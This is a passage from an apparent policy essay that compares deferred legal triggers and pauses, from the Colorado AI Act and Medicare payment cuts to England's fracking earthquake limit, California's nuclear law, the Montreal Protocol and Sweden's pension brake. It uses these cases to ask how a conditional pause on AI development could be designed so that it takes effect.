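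The act did not take effect on that date either. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court in April 2026. Accounts differ on what stopped enforcement. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports a temporary court order on 27 April, while the law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer.

By then a working group convened by Polis had spent six months on a replacement. Its supporters introduced the bill on 1 May, twelve days before the session ended, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). The House passed it on 9 May by 57 votes to 6 (PPC Land, 2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the general duty to prevent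 discrimination and mainly requires companies to tell people when automated tools materially influence an important decision about them, keep records and respect certain consumer rights.

The two years produced a compromise but hardly any evidence. Because the state never enforced the original act, nobody found out how much discrimination it would have prevented or what it would have cost. Polis's main objection in 2026 was still that the law would burden a young industry, as he had said when he signed it. So on the first question, the Colorado delay looks like a failure to act.

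It may be fairer to say that Polis and the legislature had never agreed on the duty, and that the late start let them enact it anyway and argue about it afterwards. A governor who signs a law intending to change it acquires an option to amend it. People who expected the law to protect them in 2026 misunderstood what the state had promised.

### Why postponing is the easiest vote

In most of these cases, the duty would have burdened organized groups as soon as it took effect. Doctors, unions, employers, carmakers and software companies knew what they would lose and had lobbyists to explain it. Medical groups had made repealing the Medicare formula a priority for more than a decade, according to *SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan Agreement* (2015). The beneficiaries would have been taxpayers, people with asthma or rejected job applicants, most of whom never knew a vote was taking place. The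 deficit targets fit this pattern less well, because the automatic cuts threatened many groups at once, including members of Congress who wanted to fund programs at home.

A vote to postpone is also easier to defend than a vote to repeal. Lawmakers who support a duty can say they still do, and opponents get what they want for now. Such measures are often part of bills that have to pass for other reasons. Congress raised the federal debt limit in the same act that created the deficit targets (Congressional Research Service, 2001), and later used government funding bills to delay the health plan tax.

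Each delay also makes people expect another. By 2015 the Medicare agency had a routine for holding claims while Congress wrote the next patch. In Europe, Niestadt reports, two telecoms associations asked for a longer delay before lawmakers had approved the first one. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups in Colorado were already complaining in October 2026 that they had too little time to prepare for the replacement law. Companies that expect a delay prepare less, and then being unprepared becomes a reason to grant them one.

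Unlike the dates, the two measured triggers also required larger cuts the longer Congress avoided acting on them. A 4 percent cut in doctors' fees was unpopular, but a 27 percent cut might have driven many doctors out of Medicare, so few people believed that Congress would allow it. An AI law could have the same problem if it required developers that exceeded a limit to make up all the missing safety work before continuing.

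All six of these duties were postponed, weakened or repealed, so they don't show how often deferred triggers fail in general. Nobody seems to have counted how many such triggers take effect on time. The closest large study is probably *After Enactment* (2010), in which Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed the US domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a program was more likely to be cut or ended when the parties' strength in Congress had changed since it was enacted. They studied spending programs rather than delayed duties, but the result suggests that a long delay is risky partly because it gives the law's opponents time to win elections.

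A conditional pause is also worth less when there are more chances to postpone its legal trigger. In the invented project, a conditional pause with the better test is worth 20 + 35.2p, where p is the chance that the developer actually stops after an alarm. Suppose p depends on a legal trigger that has an 80 percent chance of surviving each attempt to delay it, and that one successful attempt would keep it from binding in time. With one attempt, the plan is worth 48.2, slightly more than the 47.5 from waiting when the chance of news is 50 percent. With three attempts, p falls to 51 percent and the plan is worth 38.

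The US SAFE AI Act would risk being postponed or repealed if it passed in its current form, because its limits on capability growth would start 18 months after enactment. Its sponsors could reduce the number of attempts to delay or repeal it by choosing an earlier date. They could also start with weaker limits, so that companies and regulators could learn from them before the stricter ones applied.

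## Legal triggers that took effect, and pauses that ended

Four well-known legal triggers, concerning earthquakes, nuclear waste, the ozone layer and pensions, have taken effect. Each began or tightened a restriction when the rule required it, although politicians softened one the first time it mattered.

### The earthquake limit for shale gas

Fracking releases gas by pumping water and sand into rock at high pressure. In April and May 2011, the company Cuadrilla caused two tremors while fracking a well in Lancashire, and work stopped across Britain. Offshore Engineer's *UK to resume fracking* reports that fluid had moved into a fault that was already under stress. When ministers ended this first pause in December 2012, they introduced a "traffic light" system in which a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or above was a red light, and the company had to stop pumping for at least 18 hours.

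People cannot feel a magnitude 0.5 tremor. Each whole step on the scale means ten times as much ground movement, so a magnitude 2.9 tremor, which rattles houses, moves the ground about 250 times as much. The threshold was set low to give warning well before tremors caused harm.

Cuadrilla next fracked in late 2018, at its Preston New Road site in Lancashire. Its *Preston New Road-1z HFP Report* (2019) lists nine tremors that the company had to report, the largest of magnitude 1.5. Four of them made the company cut a fracking job short. After one of these, on 14 December, the regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, announced that Cuadrilla had stopped pumping for at least 18 hours and reduced the pressure in the well. Because of the stoppages, the company injected only 14 percent of the sand it had planned to use.

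Cuadrilla then asked for a higher limit and pointed out that other industries could cause larger tremors, according to BBC News' *UK fracking firm urges rise in quake level*. The Independent reported that 49 geoscientists, some with links to oil and gas companies, called the system "extremely conservative" and wanted a review. The government supported shale gas in principle but refused to relax the rules. It had set them in consultation with the industry and had no plans to review them, according to Climate Home News' *UK tells fracking industry it won't relax rules on earth tremors*.

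The second well, in August 2019, showed a weakness in the trigger, because all nine red-light tremors came after pumping had stopped. Cuadrilla's *Preston New Road-2 HFP Report* (2020) records the first, of magnitude 1.55, on the evening of 21 August. The company pumped again the next day, using about a third as much fluid. The largest, of magnitude 2.9, struck on 26 August, more than three days after the last injection. Nobody knows whether stopping for good on 21 August would have prevented the larger tremor.

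The regulator suspended fracking at the site after the 2.9 tremor. On 2 November, Andrea Leadsom, the energy secretary, announced a moratorium across England. The UK government's *Government ends support for fracking* explains that ministers relied on a report from the regulator that found nobody could accurately predict the probability or size of the tremors. The automatic rule had stopped work for hours at a time, but the long halt was a political decision. Leadsom announced it four days after the House of Commons voted for a general election, so electoral politics may have influenced it.

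Stopping also caused fairly little disruption. The same notice said the moratorium would not affect Britain's energy supply, because gas came from the North Sea, European pipelines and tankers. Drill or Drop (2022), a news site that covers the industry, reports that the company put its direct spending in Lancashire at £14.6 million, and that the industry had produced no gas. It also reports that 197 people complained of property damage from the largest tremor.

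The moratorium was to last until there was "compelling new evidence" about predicting and managing tremors. A Drill or Drop timeline (2022) points out that ministers did not define that phrase. Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium on 22 September 2022. S&P Global's *UK lifts moratorium on shale gas fracking* (2022) attributes the decision to energy security and record gas prices. The scientific review that the government published that day gave the decision little support. LSE's *What are the potential reserves of shale gas in the UK?* quotes the review's conclusion that fracking can cause earthquakes large enough to damage buildings.

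Truss soon resigned, and Rishi Sunak restored the moratorium 34 days after it was lifted. *2022 Statement on Shale Gas Exploration* (Shapps, 2022) called this a return to a precautionary approach. S&P Global (2022) reported that one company said it might go to court to recover its losses. Lifting the pause and restoring it each took only a minister's statement.

### California's nuclear law

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Legislators passed the law days before a referendum on a stricter measure, which voters rejected. The law's text, in Casemine's *Cal. Public Resources Code § 25524.2*, exempts four reactors then under construction at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

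The state's Energy Commission decides whether the condition is met. It has to find that a disposal technology exists and has been demonstrated, and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. In 1978 the commission found that the condition was not met, and San Diego's utility abandoned a plant it had planned in the desert.

The law then survived a court challenge. A federal district court had ruled that Congress left states no room to legislate on nuclear waste, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Pacific Legal Found. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Dev. Comm'n*, but the US Supreme Court disagreed in 1983. *Preemption*, a law journal article, explains that the court accepted the moratorium as a way to avoid economic uncertainty, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might become very expensive. The court did not treat the law as an attempt to regulate radiation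 safety, which is a federal matter.

Fifty years later, the condition is still unmet. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a waste repository, but the federal government stopped funding the project around 2010. The Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) praises the law for making the industry solve the waste problem first. The Independent Institute (2026), which favors nuclear power, calls it a de facto ban. Both descriptions are accurate, because the law has worked as written and nobody has built a new plant.

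### The Montreal Protocol's reviews

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required rich countries first to freeze their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and then to halve it by 1998. It scheduled a review for 1990 and at least every four years afterward. At least a year before each review, governments had to convene panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology, and the panels had a year to report.

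The reviews led to stricter limits. In 1990, after new measurements had tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, governments agreed to end their use by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

Under the treaty's unusual voting rule, a two-thirds majority of governments that meets certain further conditions can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. The change then binds every member without new ratification. An expert finding could therefore lead to a stricter limit within months, without giving each national legislature a chance to block it. Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

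A review date is a weaker trigger than an earthquake limit, because governments still had to decide what to do. But the scheduled cuts would have continued if they had done nothing. Industry also had substitutes to sell. The chemical company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could profit from them and announced in 1988 that it would phase out CFCs. Had the substitutes been much worse or more expensive, the same reviews might have led to postponements like California's for electric cars.

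### Sweden's pension brake

Sweden's public pension system has an automatic brake, which parliament adopted in 2001. Each year an agency calculates the balance ratio:

balance ratio = (value of future contributions + reserve funds) / pensions owed

If the ratio falls below 1, pensions grow more slowly or shrink, without a vote. When the system's finances recover, pensions grow faster than usual until they have caught up.

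The financial crisis of 2008 set off the brake for the first time. Under the original rule the ratio would have been 0.9672, which would have cut pensions by about 4.5 percent in 2010. The parties behind the pension system agreed to use a three-year average of the reserve funds instead of their value at the end of 2008. This raised the ratio to 0.9826 and reduced the cut to 3 percent. The government also lowered pensioners' taxes.

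Politicians had therefore changed the formula as soon as it was going to hurt, as the US Congress did with its deficit targets. But they kept the brake in force. Pensions fell by another 4.3 percent in 2011, partly because the averaging had only delayed some of the loss, and by 2.7 percent in 2014. The brake stopped applying in 2018, when pensions had caught up. By then Parliament had softened it again, so that a future shortfall would reduce pensions by only a third as much in the first year.

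The Swedish brake survived an election in 2010 partly because five parties, on both the left and the right, had designed the system together, so none could easily blame the others for the cuts. Pensioners also knew that the formula would restore their pensions later, whereas American doctors faced a larger cut each time Congress postponed one.

### Do temporary pauses become permanent?

One objection to pausing AI is that nobody would ever lift the pause. The chance of resuming greatly affects whether a pause is worth starting. In the invented project, a developer that could never resume should stop only if the chance of danger is above 30 percent. If a pause would instead last one period and reveal whether the project is dangerous, and a safe project would then continue, the developer should stop once the chance of danger exceeds about 1.8 percent. If a safe project had only an even chance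 of resuming, the threshold would be about 18 percent.

A US pause on some virus experiments shows that a government can stop controversial research and later restart it. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government halted new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was to last until officials had a policy for judging such work. It initially stopped 21 projects, but officials later let 10 of them continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a review process for risky proposals, and soon approved two bird flu projects.

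The government could meet this condition itself just by writing a policy, which made the pause easy to end. But critics doubted that the new review process was strict enough, and officials kept the reviewers' names secret. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous research of this kind.

Commercial whaling is the strongest evidence for the objection. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider new limits. Its scientists developed a method for setting safe catches, but in 1993 the commission declined to adopt it, and the chair of the scientific committee resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method in principle a year later but has never used it to set a commercial catch.

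Lifting the whaling moratorium takes a three-quarters majority. In 2006, its opponents won a 33 to 32 vote declaring it no longer necessary, but it stayed in place. Many members had also come to believe that killing whales was wrong however many there were, so evidence about whale numbers could not persuade them. An AI pause could become hard to lift in the same way if people who worry about catastrophe win the support of people who oppose AI because of jobs or electricity bills.

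California's law has lasted even longer, but on paper it is much easier to end. Under the clause reproduced by LegalFix, the Energy Commission may approve plants 100 legislative days after it finds that the condition is met, unless both houses pass a law to void the finding. The law does not require a waste site to be open. But only the federal government can meet the condition, so a utility that wants to build a plant can do nothing to end the pause, and California's law puts little pressure on the federal government to act.

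The Daily Journal's *Is California ready to revisit nuclear?* (2026) reports that rising electricity demand and an oil shock have led policymakers to reconsider California's nuclear power law, which also faces a new legal challenge.

England's 2011 pause on fracking ended after about a year and a half, once the government had a rule to replace it. The 2019 pause may become permanent without anyone finding out whether fracking can be safe. Whitehead (2026), in *Fracking*, told Parliament in June that the moratorium was still in force and that, under a new bill, the government would issue no new licences to explore new fields, including licences usable for shale gas. The government introduced the bill on 4 November, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands* (2026), and the Commons began its main debate on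 it on 2 December.

Even the planned permanent ban would not rule out all future fracking. Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026) reports that ministers will not ban a related technique that uses less fluid. Reform UK, a rival party, has promised to bring fracking back, according to BBC News' *Labour plans new law to ban fracking permanently*.

The objection is therefore right about some pauses but not others, and much of the difference comes from the conditions for ending them. Sweden's brake released when a number recovered, and the virus pause ended when officials finished a task. Ending the whaling moratorium requires a supermajority, and California's condition depends on a government the state does not control. An AI pause that lasted until somebody proved AI safe would be hard to end, like the last two. One that lasted until outside evaluators had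 confirmed particular safeguards would be easier to end, although developers might then press for weak safeguards.

A pause can also end too early. Truss lifted the fracking pause before anyone had met its condition, because high gas prices had made it more expensive. By the 1980s whaling was a small industry, and nuclear construction had become so costly that few American utilities wanted to start a plant anywhere. AI companies would have far more money and many more customers behind a campaign to resume than either industry had. For AI, an early end seems at least as likely as a permanent pause, especially if a rival country appeared to be catching up.

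### What the working triggers had in common

The table compares these four triggers with the six that lawmakers or regulators postponed, weakened or repealed. "Few sunk assets" means people had not yet invested much in what the rule would stop or change. "Substitutes" means they had an acceptable alternative. Several entries are matters of judgment.

| Trigger | Measurable threshold | Independent decision maker | Takes effect without a new vote | Few sunk assets | Substitutes |
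|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Took effect** | | | | | |
| England's earthquake limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's nuclear law | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly at first |
| Sweden's pension brake | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Postponed, weakened or repealed** | | | | | |
| Medicare payment formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
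| US deficit targets | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| US tax on costly health plans | Yes, a date | Not needed | Yes | No | Yes |
| California zero-emission mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Yes, a date | Not needed | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Colorado AI Act | Yes, a date | Not needed | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The six triggers that failed all had a clear threshold and an automatic start, so their opponents needed a new vote to stop them, and they got one. An independent decision maker helps against biased measurement, but Congress could still cancel a Medicare cut even if the agency calculated it correctly every year.

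The two groups differ more clearly in how much had already been built and whether substitutes were available. England and California stopped industries that had built little of what the rules would block, and both had other sources of energy. Sweden is the main exception. Its brake affected millions of people who depended on their pensions, but the cuts were small, the formula would reverse them, and the parties had agreed on the formula in advance. Such agreement may allow a trigger to take effect even when sunk assets are large and substitutes are lacking.

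Ten cases cannot establish this, because with five features to compare, some pattern would probably appear by chance, and anyone filling in the table already knows how each case ended. The cases are also famous, so triggers that quietly took effect, or that legislators removed before anyone noticed, are missing.

None of the ten cases involved a strategic rivalry like the one over AI. American gas companies gained no lasting power over England when it stopped fracking. Norway, Iceland and Japan have hunted whales commercially since the moratorium began, but this did not endanger the countries that stopped. The Montreal Protocol came closest, because its members feared losing business to countries outside it. They restricted CFC trade with those countries, which gave them a reason to join. Chip export controls might give the US some similar leverage over AI, but a country that believed AI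 would decide the balance of power could accept a heavy loss of trade.

The harms were different too. The tremors at Preston New Road began small, so the first ones served as warnings. A later study, in the Oil and Gas Authority's *Summary report of the scientific analysis of the data*, estimated that the largest one would have slightly damaged about 52 buildings. The trigger failed to prevent that tremor, but the harm was limited enough for the regulator to tolerate the failure and learn from it. Another study in the same report traced the tremor to a fault nobody had detected, even though Cuadrilla had already fracked another well about 200 meters away.

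### Which of these features AI has

In late 2026, computing power, test scores and perplexity are candidates for a measurable threshold, but governments and companies have not agreed on a value at which anyone must stop. AI also lacks an independent decision maker. Outside evaluators can examine some companies' models, but the companies usually decide whether to halt, and the bills that would create a federal regulator have not passed. Development continues by default, and Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse this only for the release of models.

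Sunk assets are the biggest obstacle to an AI pause, since the four largest spenders alone expect to invest more than $720 billion this year. Substitutes are less of a problem if the pause covers only new models, because businesses could keep using existing ones, much as Britain kept burning gas from other sources. California avoided some of the problem of sunk assets by exempting reactors already under construction and stopping those that were only planned. An AI rule could similarly exempt existing models and data centers and apply to larger training runs that have not begun. Each year of construction would add to what such a rule had to exempt.
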